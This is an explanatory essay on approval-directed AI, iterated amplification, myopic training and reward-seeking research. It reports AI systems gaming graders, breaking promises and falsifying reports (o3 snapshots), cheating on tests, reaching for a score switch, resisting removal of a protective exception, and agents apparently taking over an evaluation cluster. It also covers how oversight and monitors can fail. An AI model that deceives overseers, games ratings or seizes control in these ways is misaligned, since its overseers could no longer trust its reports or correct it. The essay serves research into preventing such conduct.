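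Byrnes and Shah also disagreed about how to count the ways an AI could drift. Byrnes imagined a million of them, and thought it unlikely that something would pull the AI back from every one. Shah thought a single argument could cover them all. He gave the example that most ways of handling a glass would break it, but the glasses in his house are intact because people choose how to handle them. A commenter called Vaniver distinguished the claim that a corrigible AI will stay corrigible from the claim that a partly corrigible AI will help people make it fully corrigible, and found the second less plausible. Byrnes doubted both, and gave the example of an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it won't cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. This AI looks more than 99.9% corrigible, but it would work against any attempt to remove the exception, so c is zero for this error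 in the simple model above.

An approval-directed agent would avoid some of this. If Arthur followed its rule exactly, it would add an exception to protect Hugh's best friend only if it expected Hugh to approve. But Hugh might well approve. If asked today whether Arthur should ever help him hurt his friend, he would be appalled and might gladly make the exception permanent. Arthur could then refuse a later order from Hugh without having drifted.

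### Testing a ship in a lake

Christiano's argument depends on people and AI systems continuing to find errors to correct. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, expects them to run out of visible errors before they reach the most dangerous ones.

Gillen imagines someone who has to build a new kind of cargo ship and can test it only in a lake. The customer needs it to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The first ships leak or handle badly, and the builder fixes these faults until the ship passes every test. After that, the builder can learn nothing more from the lake and has to work out in theory what waves, salt and rust will do.

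Gillen argues that nobody understands training well enough to predict how an AI will behave after it has helped run ten large research projects, installed improvements to itself with the engineers' approval, and thought deeply about why it does what it does. The easiest way to remove a fault is to train the AI on examples of it, but this may only teach the AI to pass the tests.

Several of his examples of hidden faults involve approval. An AI might behave well because it imagines how an overseer would react. If the imagined overseer doesn't become more sophisticated as the AI does, the AI can easily trick or out-argue him. If the AI consults the imagined overseer only on matters where the overseer knows more than it does, it will eventually stop consulting him. And if the AI imagines the overseer in enough detail to know his blind spots, it can avoid whatever he would notice and still do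 things he wouldn't approve of on reflection. While Hugh still understood most of what Arthur did, Arthur's model of him could have faults like these without anyone noticing.

Max Harms, who had proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, came to agree that the basin metaphor hides a difficulty. Two AI systems might be almost equally corrigible but have completely different designs, so the last small improvement in corrigibility could require building a new mind. Harms had also published a formula meant to capture something like corrigibility, and later realised that an AI maximising it would have reason to ruin the universe. None of the researchers who read it seem to have noticed, although few had checked it closely. If experts can miss such a flaw in a few lines of mathematics, Hugh could easily miss a similar one in a large rewrite.

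Gillen concludes that this way of building advanced AI is almost guaranteed to fail. He bases this on his attempts to list faults that could pass every test, and admits that someone looking for faults may think of many implausible ones. He agrees that better tools for seeing inside AI systems would make success more likely, though he expects the benefit to level off quickly.

A commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice a problem as it began to appear, and report it while it still wanted to help. Gillen accepted that this could happen, but thought most such changes would be sudden, because people who realise they don't endorse a habit usually realise it all at once. Another commenter disagreed, because people often lose their religion in stages, as their suspicions grow. Gillen thought this was a decent analogy, with the engineers in the position of a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early,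 and he agreed that this sometimes works.

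## How did approval direction lead to iterated amplification?

Several of the hidden faults Gillen describes arise because the AI improves while its overseer doesn't. Christiano planned for the two to improve together. No unaided person could keep up with an agent much cleverer than people, but a person helped by a team of slightly weaker agents might.

### Hugh asks Arthur about Arthur

In December 2014, Christiano called this idea bootstrapping. By thinking for a long time, a weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one slightly smarter than itself. He expected this to continue until the agents were limited by the available technology rather than by the overseer's ability.

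Bootstrapping requires only a small change to the definition of approval, which is to let Hugh consult Arthur before rating an action. For example, if Arthur proposes ordering 200 copies of a new novel, Hugh can ask another copy of Arthur how similar novels have sold. That copy picks the reply it expects Hugh to rate most highly, and Hugh could ask a third copy whether the sales figures include returns before he rates the reply. The consultations could go on forever, but they don't all have to take place because Arthur relies on predictions of Hugh's ratings.

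At first Arthur is little help, so Hugh's ratings are about as good as those he would give alone. As Arthur learns, its help makes Hugh's ratings better informed, and Arthur then learns from those ratings. What Arthur tells Hugh therefore affects how Arthur will behave later.

In 2016, Christiano named an idealised version of this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", after Yudkowsky suggested a recursive acronym. In HCH, Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Asking it is like asking another Hugh, who can ask further Hughs, and so on. HCH uses a vast number of Hughs who each think for a short time, instead of one Hugh who reflects for a thousand years. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems.

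Nobody can build HCH itself, but a program could stand in for the machine either by predicting what Hugh would say after consulting the program, or by choosing the answer Hugh would rate most highly after consulting it. Christiano guessed that a program choosing answers by Hugh's ratings could be as capable as the underlying AI allowed, but that one predicting Hugh's words probably couldn't.

### The loop

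Slides by Christiano (2017) present a training scheme called ALBA as a way of bootstrapping reward functions for reinforcement learning. He wanted to be able to make an aligned version of whatever kind of AI turned out to work best, because otherwise developers would have a reason to skimp on alignment. The scheme later became known as iterated distillation and amplification, or just iterated amplification. It works like this:

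1. Start with an Arthur that knows nothing.
2. Have Hugh answer questions with the help of many copies of the current Arthur. This is amplification.
3. Train a new Arthur to give the same answers quickly and without Hugh, or to give answers that Hugh and his helpers approve of. This is distillation.
4. Replace the old Arthur with the new one and go back to step 2.

Writing H for Hugh and A(t) for Arthur after t rounds,

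A(t + 1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(t))).

AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, improved in a similar way. Its neural network suggested moves, a slow search used the network many times to find better moves, and the network then learned to suggest the better moves directly. Unlike a game of Go, which has rules that determine the winner, Hugh's answers have no external standard. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) explains that the standard is implicit in how the person combines the pieces.

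Suppose Hugh wants to know which of two wholesalers, Northern or Southern, should supply his Christmas order. He can ask at most four questions before answering, and the first Arthur can only look up single facts.

In the first round, Hugh works on smaller questions. To compare costs, he asks what each wholesaler charges for the books and for delivery. Northern charges £1,400 and £60, and Southern charges £1,300 and £100, so Southern is £60 cheaper. To compare reliability, he asks how many orders he placed with each last year and how many came late. Northern was late with 2 of 40 orders (5%) and Southern with 12 of 40 (30%). After training on thousands of answers like these, a second Arthur can answer questions about total cost or lateness immediately.

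In the second round, Hugh asks the new Arthur how much cheaper Southern is and how much more often it is late. He knows a late Christmas order would lose him about £400. The extra risk with Southern costs him 0.25 × £400 = £100 on average, more than the £60 he would save, so he chooses Northern. A third Arthur then learns to answer this kind of question directly. If Hugh also hates disappointing his customers, he will count that against Southern, and the third Arthur will learn this preference along with the arithmetic.

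Hugh couldn't have answered the whole question in the first round, because the answer needed eight facts and he could ask for only four. Each round can multiply the number of facts behind an answer by four, so after ten rounds an answer could draw on about a million facts (4¹⁰).

### A new Arthur in every round

Arthur adopted the profit goal only if Hugh rated that option highest. In iterated amplification, the training process replaces Arthur in every round without Arthur having to propose it. But the old Arthur still influences its successor by helping Hugh produce the answers or ratings used in training.

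Suppose the second Arthur ignores half of Southern's late orders. Hugh now thinks Southern is late 15% of the time, so the extra risk seems to cost only £40, and he chooses Southern. The third Arthur learns to treat this as the right answer. Hugh has done nothing wrong, and he won't notice the mistake unless he checks the records himself.

The argument for safety is an induction. Hugh behaves well, and if every round preserves good behaviour, then every later Arthur will behave well too. For this to produce an Arthur that is both safe and very capable, at least three things must be true:

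- A team made up of Hugh and well-behaved Arthurs also behaves well.
- Training produces a new Arthur that behaves as well as the team, even in situations that didn't come up in training.
- Hugh and his helpers can always do better than a single helper, so that the process doesn't stall.

Under Christiano's ravine argument, each round could be slightly imperfect, as long as later rounds correct the errors. The team of agents doesn't have to be efficient either. Christiano and colleagues say that if ten agents together do only 10% better than one, the new agent can still learn from them.

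One critic of ALBA doubted that "aligned" means anything apart from a level of ability. A reward function might match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few strange ones that people can imagine, but a more capable agent could create circumstances that nobody has imagined. Christiano thought it was plausible to speak of an agent as aligned at a given level of ability. But he said it was reasonable to question his abstractions, and that this was a likely place for his entire approach to break down.

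### Copying the overseer or winning approval

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares the two kinds of distillation. In imitative amplification, the new model learns to give the answer that the person and the old model would give together. In approval-based amplification, the new model learns to give the answer they would rate most highly, as Arthur does.

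With unlimited data and computing power, imitative amplification leads to HCH. Hubinger thinks people have some chance of making HCH safe, because it consists entirely of humans whose behaviour they can control. The limit of approval-based amplification is harder to analyse. It also contains humans, but each relies on a model trained to please another human, who relies on another such model. Any of these models might learn to game the ratings. Hubinger adds that rewarding a model for approval gives it a direct incentive to fool the human, which could make it more likely to hide facts or obscure its own workings from inspection.

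However, he also sees advantages in approval. People often find it easier to recognise a good idea than to come up with one, so a model that seeks approval might offer arguments that no human would have thought of. People will soon notice bad arguments if the flaws show quickly, but if the flaws take years to show, approval-based training will look better than it is.

People could turn approval back into imitation by rating each answer on how close it is to what they would have said. Hubinger doubted that this would prevent gaming, because people would have to read the model's answer to rate it, and reading it could change what they thought.

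Despite these risks, Christiano moved towards approval-based amplification, and so did Ought, a non-profit studying how people split up questions. According to a commenter who had discussed it with them by email, Christiano was worried about what happens when the overseer becomes more capable than the model in training can ever be. Such a model can't copy the overseer exactly, and the closest copy may be useless. For example, if the right total is £1,460, an answer of £9,460 has three of its four digits correct, but Hugh would much rather hear "about £1,500". An overseer who gives ratings can reward the most useful answer the model can give. The commenter suggested that the overseer could instead simplify its own answers, as a teacher does for a child.

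William Saunders, who took part in the same discussion, also thought approval-based amplification could be safe, but said he still needed to give a fuller argument. He found it easier to test with human volunteers, because they could complete tasks with fewer subquestions. He wanted to use imitation wherever possible and approval only where necessary. But he suspected that many problems could be solved only by searching for answers people would approve of. In that case, even an imitative system would have to run such a search, which would reintroduce the old dangers.

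### Five puzzles

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five puzzles that a computer can already solve, so they could check the answers. A short program took Hugh's place and split each question into easier ones. To call this program less often, they trained a second neural network to imitate it.

In one puzzle, 64 items are shuffled the same way each time, and the task is to find where an item ends up after a given number of shuffles. To find where it is after 16 shuffles, the program first gets its position after 8, and then gets the position an item starting there would reach after another 8. The model learned to answer for small numbers of shuffles first, and those answers then helped train it on larger ones.

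| Puzzle | Questions the program had to split |
|---|---|
| Find where an item ends up after repeated shuffles | 7,000 |
| Work out one variable in a chain of 64 definitions | 6,000 |
| Add up a function's values for all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Find the label shared by a connected group of points | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

The experiments compared iterated amplification with a model trained directly on correct answers, which needed tens of millions of them. Iterated amplification solved all five puzzles without using correct answers to the full questions, with at worst a modest slowdown. It took about twice as much computation per question. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the aim as matching direct training with less information, rather than beating it.

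In the shuffling puzzle, accuracy fell only slightly with each level of difficulty, even though errors could have built up from one level to the next. If an answer depends on 64 simpler answers, and each is right 99% of the time, all 64 will be right only 53% of the time.

The experiments show that a model can learn a task from instructions for splitting it up, even while the system that trains it keeps changing. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The experiments also used imitation, so they didn't test whether a model would learn to game its overseer's approval.

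### What later work found

Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. Researchers had done more work on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Debate helped the judge when the debaters had information the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information, debate helped little, and further rounds didn't help.

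Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied a process with the same inductive structure as Christiano's. A trusted model oversees a stronger untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. The study measured how success in four games depends on the general ability of each side, and used the results to calculate how often the whole process would work. It expressed differences in ability as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent would expect to score about 91%. With a gap of 400 points to cover, the calculated success rates were:

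| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |

The rates fall further when the final system is even stronger. They are low for an induction that has to hold in every round, although the overseer in these games faces an opponent, and Christiano hopes never to train an AI that acts as one. If he succeeds, the overseer's task should be easier. But Hugh can't assume that Christiano has succeeded while checking whether the new Arthur is safe.

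*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that splitting up a task and delegating the parts helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subquestions revealed what a conversation was about, but nobody asked whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. Hugh could have the same problem with a new Arthur. His helpers might confirm that it adds up costs correctly and finds every late order without noticing that it unduly favors one wholesaler.

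AI developers still rely on versions of the idea. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* points out that the safety plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both involve using one generation of AI to help align the next. It describes various ways this could fail and expresses doubt that companies will spend enough on it.

### Good clerks in a bad bureaucracy

Yudkowsky's main objection, from 2018, is that a system made of well-behaved parts may not behave well. If kind and honest people carried out the steps of a computer program by hand without knowing what it does, the program could be designing a weapon, and their kindness would have no effect on it. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about an English speaker in a room who answers Chinese messages by following written rules. If the room as a whole orders dinner in Chinese, the person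 inside has no way of getting the dishes he likes.

Christiano had described people who work for a single day, pass questions to one another, and never see the whole problem. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He asked how people who could learn only basic algebra in a day would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. If they succeeded by following rules they didn't understand, he saw no reason to expect the result to share their good intentions.

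Christiano had raised a similar difficulty in *Capability amplification* (2019), which asks how people who have never encountered calculus, and who each have one day, could together write a good textbook on general relativity. None of them has time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people who somehow still write correct sentences about it. He said this sounded like a hard problem.

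He replied to Yudkowsky that he wasn't claiming that good parts always make a good whole. In his view, a system becomes dangerous because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them without introducing it, and repeat. He agreed that if the agents together ran a search for whatever would please them most, the original problem would return. Whether they could become more capable without such a search depended on how far people can split up difficult thinking, which he hoped to settle with experiments.

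This answers the general objection, since Yudkowsky's honest clerks do harm only if the program they are running is harmful. But Christiano still needs a way to tell whether a large team has started a dangerous search when no member sees the whole of it. The 2026 result on deception suggests this could be difficult, because splitting up the work can hide what the overseer needs to notice.

Yudkowsky was more hopeful about exact imitation. Suppose somebody trains an AI to write programs that solve Rubik's Cubes, and one of its programs also uses the computer's memory to send out phone signals. A test that checks only whether the program solves cubes won't detect this. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person wouldn't add the signals, because the person wouldn't. But Yudkowsky thought an AI would have to be more capable than a person to copy one perfectly, just as people can outthink a pocket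 calculator but need pencil and paper to imitate it. People would then need to trust a very powerful AI before the process could begin.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible, and said his plan didn't depend on it. He was relying on a smarter overseer who could see enough of the new agent's reasoning to notice unwanted side effects, and on separate methods for finding the rare situations in which an agent would behave badly. He would largely give up on the approach if convinced that either was impossible. Yudkowsky concluded that people couldn't use this scheme to align a powerful AI unless they already had an aligned superintelligence, but he still recommended giving Christiano as much funding as Christiano could use.

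### Approval without amplification

Byrnes would drop iterated amplification but thinks approval direction may be worth keeping. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he predicts that AI systems trained by iterated amplification would be too weak to play an important part in causing or preventing a catastrophe from superintelligent AI. One of his reasons is that a system can't learn how to keep learning just by imitating people. He also calls the whole effort to have humans supervise very advanced AI a dead end.

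Arthur's rule doesn't specify how Hugh should become wise enough to rate Arthur's actions, so it makes sense to separate approval direction from amplification. But amplification was Christiano's way of making Hugh wise enough. Without amplification or a replacement for it, an approval-directed agent might still avoid lying to Hugh, but Hugh would be no better at judging whether the agent's next version was safe.

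## Does training on approval make an agent short-sighted?

So far, Arthur has followed its rule by design. A developer who wanted to build an agent like Arthur today would have to train a neural network on someone's ratings and hope that it chose actions the way Christiano described. One method, called myopic training, is to score each action when the agent takes it and ignore whatever happens later. In reinforcement learning, this means setting the discount factor γ to zero.

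The idea appeals to people who worry about self-modification. If Arthur adds up its ratings over a hundred days, it has a reason to refuse any rewrite that would end the ratings. If it cares only about today's rating, it has no reason to stop a different program from collecting tomorrow's, or to make its later self easier to please. Approval direction therefore inspired several proposals for short-sighted AI. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, counted five among the eleven designs that Hubinger compared in 2020. He wasn't convinced by any of them, and his critique that year is still the most thorough.

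### Training and reasoning

Myopic training does not determine how the trained agent will reason. Suppose Hugh rates each stock order as soon as Arthur places it. He gives an October order a high rating if it will leave the shop well stocked at Christmas, so Arthur learns to think about Christmas. Arthur might do so only to predict Hugh's rating, or it might have come to want a well-stocked shop. In the second case, it has a goal and Omohundro's reasons to protect that goal. Arthur would place the same orders in both cases, so Hugh could not tell from the orders which was true.

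In 2021, Adam Shimi and Hubinger tried to specify short-sighted reasoning directly with a decision rule called LCDT. It modifies causal decision theory, which picks the action with the best expected effects. An LCDT agent draws a diagram of what causes what, deletes every arrow from its own decision to another agent, including its later self, and works out the effects of its action from what remains.

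Suppose Arthur is considering hiding a late delivery from Hugh. Hiding it would help only by changing what Hugh believes and does. LCDT removes the causal arrow from Arthur's decision to Hugh's, so Arthur calculates that Hugh will behave the same way whatever it does, and sees nothing to gain from hiding the delivery. For the same reason, it sees no benefit in rewriting its later self. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent makes this mistake about its own future, and LCDT extends it to all other agents. Both agents therefore have no reason to avoid damaging their later selves by accident. LCDT also requires the agent to recognise other agents. If Arthur took Hugh's bookkeeper for part of the accounting software, it could still plan to deceive her. LCDT only describes the kind of agent developers should aim for, and they would still need a way to train a network to become one.

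### Turning approval into reward

Ngo mainly argues that myopic training doesn't inherently change the kind of thinking that gets rewarded. He showed that for any way of approving actions, there is an ordinary reward that would make a far-sighted agent choose the same actions.

The argument uses these symbols:

- s is the agent's present situation, a is the action it takes, and s′ is the situation that follows.
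- a′ is any action available in s′.
- M(s, a) is the supervisor's approval of action a in situation s.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking a in s and arriving in s′.
- γ is the far-sighted agent's discount factor, between 0 and 1.

A far-sighted reinforcement learner can choose its actions with a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes a now and acts as well as possible from then on. The optimal Q-function is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best next action:

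Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Ngo put M in the place of Q and solved for the reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max over a′ of M(s′, a′).

Suppose Hugh rates ordering a novel now at 5, and would rate the best action at the next step at 4. With γ = 0.9, the matching reward for ordering is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. Suppose he rates waiting for a sale at 4, and would rate the best action after that at 1. The matching reward for waiting is then 4 − 0.9 × 1 = 3.1.

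| Action | Approval now | Best approval next | Reward now | Reward plus discounted future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order now | 5 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 + 3.6 = 5 |
| Wait for a sale | 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 + 0.9 = 4 |

The myopic agent compares 5 for ordering the novel with 4 for waiting, so it orders the novel. The far-sighted agent would get more immediate reward by waiting, but it looks ahead, finds a total of 5 for ordering and 4 for waiting, and also orders the novel.

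If working out what will happen at Christmas helps an agent get a high total reward, it also helps the agent predict which orders Hugh will rate highly. Both kinds of training then reinforce the same planning. Ngo concluded that myopic training could produce agents that make long-term plans and are dangerous for the usual reasons.

The equivalence doesn't show that agents trained on approval *will* be dangerous. Alex Turner, who studies when AI systems seek power, pointed out that the same reasoning would also count harmless agents as dangerous. If a computer assigned every action a fixed, random approval value, some reward function would make the resulting behaviour optimal, but an agent that acts at random isn't trying to take over anything. Turner added that the conversion may be impossible if rewards can depend only on outcomes. So anyone arguing that approval is dangerous has to examine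 how people decide what to approve of.

### If the agent can reach the controls

The proof also assumes that the agent can't interfere with its own training. Suppose Arthur can reach a switch that sets its score to 10 for one step. Getting there takes three steps that earn nothing, while working earns 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, four steps of work are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.4, and going to the switch is worth 0.73 × 10, or about 7.3. A far-sighted learner therefore goes to the switch, while a myopic learner compares 0 with 1 at the first step and keeps working. The myopic learner would still flip the switch if it were already next to it. Uesato and colleagues saw this pattern in their apple-collecting agents.

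Ngo accepted that the two kinds of training could differ sharply here, but doubted that this would matter in practice. If people take even basic precautions, an agent should find it hard to change the code that runs its own training, so it is very unlikely to do so by accident. An agent that managed it would have intended to, so people need to prevent that intention from forming. He didn't expect an agent to form this intention by learning about the training process, because its goals would be largely set before it was clever enough to understand how people had trained it. He called this reasoning very speculative.

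Ngo's confidence in basic precautions looks less justified now than it did in 2020. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, discusses an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. The agents probably didn't discover how to do this by random exploration, so the incident is consistent with Ngo's view that agents intend to take control before they do it. But if ordinary training can produce agents that look for ways to take control, the case is stronger for a method that doesn't reward them for continuing to look.

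### Judging before the results are in

Ngo's second objection was that myopic training requires too much of the supervisor. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could learn from a few lines of code that checked who had won. To train it on approval, somebody would have had to understand the advantages of each move beforehand. He thought this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

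The same difficulty arises with much simpler work. If Arthur emails a wholesaler to ask for a discount, Hugh has to judge the email immediately. In ordinary training, he could give the email 0 and reward Arthur when the reply arrived, and the learning algorithm would pass some of the credit back to the email. Ngo's examples were judging a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after somebody has tried it.

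Hugh could wait until a series of actions is over and then rate each of them, which Ngo called semi-myopia. This gives Hugh the missing information, but it also allows the manipulation that short-sightedness was supposed to prevent. If Arthur's first nine actions persuade Hugh that the tenth has had a wonderful result, Hugh will approve of all ten. The training then reinforces the nine steps of persuasion, just as a large reward at the end would have done. Farquhar and colleagues encountered a related problem when they used final scores in place of approval.

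Ngo's third objection was that even a supervisor who judges in advance can be manipulated. He imagined people training an AI to write bestselling novels. To prevent it from manipulating them, they let it write only one paragraph at a time, and they rate each paragraph as it comes. The AI plans a novel with a lot of pro-AI propaganda and submits the first paragraph. The supervisor can't judge this paragraph without predicting how the book will continue. While doing so, the supervisor is exposed to the propaganda, is swayed a little, and rates the paragraph slightly higher. The training has now rewarded a plan to manipulate the supervisor before the AI has carried it out.

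The supervisor might try to predict that the book will contain propaganda without working out what it says. But the propaganda may be part of what makes the book sell, and then the supervisor has to examine it to judge the plan. Making all predictions vaguer doesn't easily solve the problem either. Ngo compared the novel to a rocket that an AI builds in a simulation. To approve of making a certain bolt, the supervisor must foresee, perhaps months ahead, that the rocket will need it. Ngo thought that engineering generally depends on exact details more than persuasion does. So a supervisor whose predictions are too vague to reproduce the propaganda will usually be unable to supervise the rocket.

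Hubinger replied that this doesn't apply to imitation. When people train a model to give the answer they would have given, they score its answer by how closely it matches theirs, not by its consequences. Ngo thought this was reasonable but didn't expect imitation to compete with other methods.

The rocket comparison is the weakest part of the argument. It shows that a supervisor needs detailed predictions, but someone can study a persuasive text in detail without being persuaded, especially with help from others who are looking for tricks. It is hard to say how often that would work against a very capable writer.

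### Small mistakes

Shah agreed with what he took to be Ngo's main point, that myopic training needn't lead to myopic reasoning, and said he had never seen myopic reasoning as its major benefit. He also accepted that having to predict consequences significantly handicaps the supervisor. But he argued that somebody has to predict them, because nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action. In ordinary training the agent makes the predictions, and people can't yet trust it to pursue what they consider good. Myopic training leaves the predictions to the human, perhaps with the agent's help.

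Shah saw a benefit in training on approval because small errors in approval are much less likely to reward a catastrophe than small errors in a reward function. He mentioned a well-known program that played a boat-racing game for points and learned to drive in circles because that earned more points than finishing the race. A person rating its actions would have disapproved of the circles. Shah also thought that most simple rewards give an agent reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since that helps with almost any task. Approval gives it such a reason only if the person thinks those are the right things to do.

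Ngo answered that if a supervisor approves of actions according to how many berries they are likely to produce, the agent will still learn to gather resources. Shah said the supervisor would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries. Ngo replied that a supervisor who noticed this could just as well penalise it through the reward. Shah thought people were better at judging actions than at designing rewards. For example, most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and he doubted that they reach that judgement by adding up the consequences.

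In the worst case, errors of the same size in approval and in reward do equal harm. Suppose every approval value is within ε of the ideal Q-value. An agent that always takes the action with the highest approval can fall short of the best total reward by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), because it may make a slightly wrong choice at every step. The bound is the same for a far-sighted agent whose rewards are each off by up to ε. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, either agent could lose 2. Shah's claim must therefore be about the mistakes people tend to make. It is plausible that a tired supervisor's errors are scattered, while an agent can exploit an error in a reward function repeatedly. But if Hugh consistently overrates one kind of order, Arthur can exploit that repeatedly too.

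Demski, who sympathised with both sides, suggested that a useful definition of myopic training should guarantee, as Shah wanted, that small errors in the training signal don't become huge errors in the outcome. Whether a signal meets this standard depends on how its errors spread. In HCH, the idealised tree of Hughs who consult one another, occasional unrelated mistakes do little harm. But a false belief about what people value could affect every answer that depends on it, and copying HCH one answer at a time wouldn't prevent that.

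By the end of the exchange, Ngo and Shah agreed on what divided them. Shah thought people could judge actions without estimating their consequences, at least if amplification or debate made the overseer more capable than the agent. He conceded that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than itself would probably have to focus on consequences. Ngo said the answer would depend on what actually happens during amplification. For the time being, he preferred to add some myopic supervision to mostly far-sighted training.

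### Teaching a model what its grader likes

Christiano once hoped to get approval-directed agents from supervised learning, but he has become far less hopeful about what training on scores produces. In his 2026 lectures, he argued that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A model that pursues high scores isn't an approval-directed agent like Arthur, because it treats approval as a goal.

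A model that wants to please its grader (the automated process that scores its work) and one that wants to do what people intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards what people intend. Good behaviour alone therefore can't show which one a developer has trained. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too.

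They couldn't just put the grader's preferences in the prompt, because models often recognise that as a test. One model said that it should side with users because graders would reward that. So the researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the preference was a fact. The method works like this:

1. Choose two ways of doing something that exclude each other, such as two styles of writing a loop in a computer program.
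2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers the first style and users prefer the second.
3. Train another copy on documents in which these preferences are the other way round.
4. Give both copies the same tasks. The grader gap is how much more often the first copy uses the first style.

The documents had to include an opposing preference because, when they described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. In that case, a model might have adopted the grader's style to please its users.

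The researchers applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a long reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against the leadership instead, the gap changed comparatively little over the run. Training had made the model more sensitive to graders, rather than to authority in general.

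The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

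| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any of the documents. The rate changed substantially when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though it had also learned that the company's leaders prefer a finished task. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

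To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's largest gap was for the party it had learned to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The cheating version of one open model had a grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a second model, which had learned the cheating less strongly.

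These results come mostly from coding, where models have had heavy reinforcement learning and get clear hints about how graders will score them. The results may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

### Why varied training might favour the grader

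One explanation for the trend in o3 is that working out what the grader rewards is useful on every task. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training episodes. If they all involve the same task, a trick specific to that task can earn a reward 10,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 1,000 tasks, a trick specific to one task can earn a reward only ten times, but working out what the grader rewards can still help in all 10,000 episodes.

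Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for testing arguments like this, which researchers now mostly make in words. It measures the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make thinking about reward dominate by the end even if it was rare at the start. If Olmo's training was less varied than o3's, that might explain why vigji found no effect, but this is a guess.

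Even when training is myopic and every action receives a separate approval score, an agent does better if it can work out what the person giving the scores will like. In one respect this is good for approval direction, because Arthur's rule requires that skill.

### A grader is not yet an overseer

Like Arthur, the late o3 snapshot changes its choices when its beliefs about ratings change. A model with a fixed goal of finishing tasks would have broken its promise at about the same rate in both conditions. However, the snapshot followed the approval of an automated grader over that of the people who built it, so in Christiano's terms it had the wrong overseer.

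Knowing that a model sides with the grader also tells us little about why it does. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A model of the second kind would please its grader for the reason Christiano wanted to remove, and would stop once the grader had no power over it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

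These tests also don't distinguish a model that aims for the best rating for its present action from one that aims for the highest total, because breaking the promise could serve either aim. The two would respond differently to an offer like the profit goal in Hugh's bookshop. Arthur would accept it once Hugh favoured it, but a model that aims for the highest total would refuse.

Arthur also goes by what Hugh *would* say, even when Hugh will never hear about the order. A trained model, by contrast, may aim for high ratings only when it expects to be rated. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated freely on graded work but refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It would comply with requests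 like that when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

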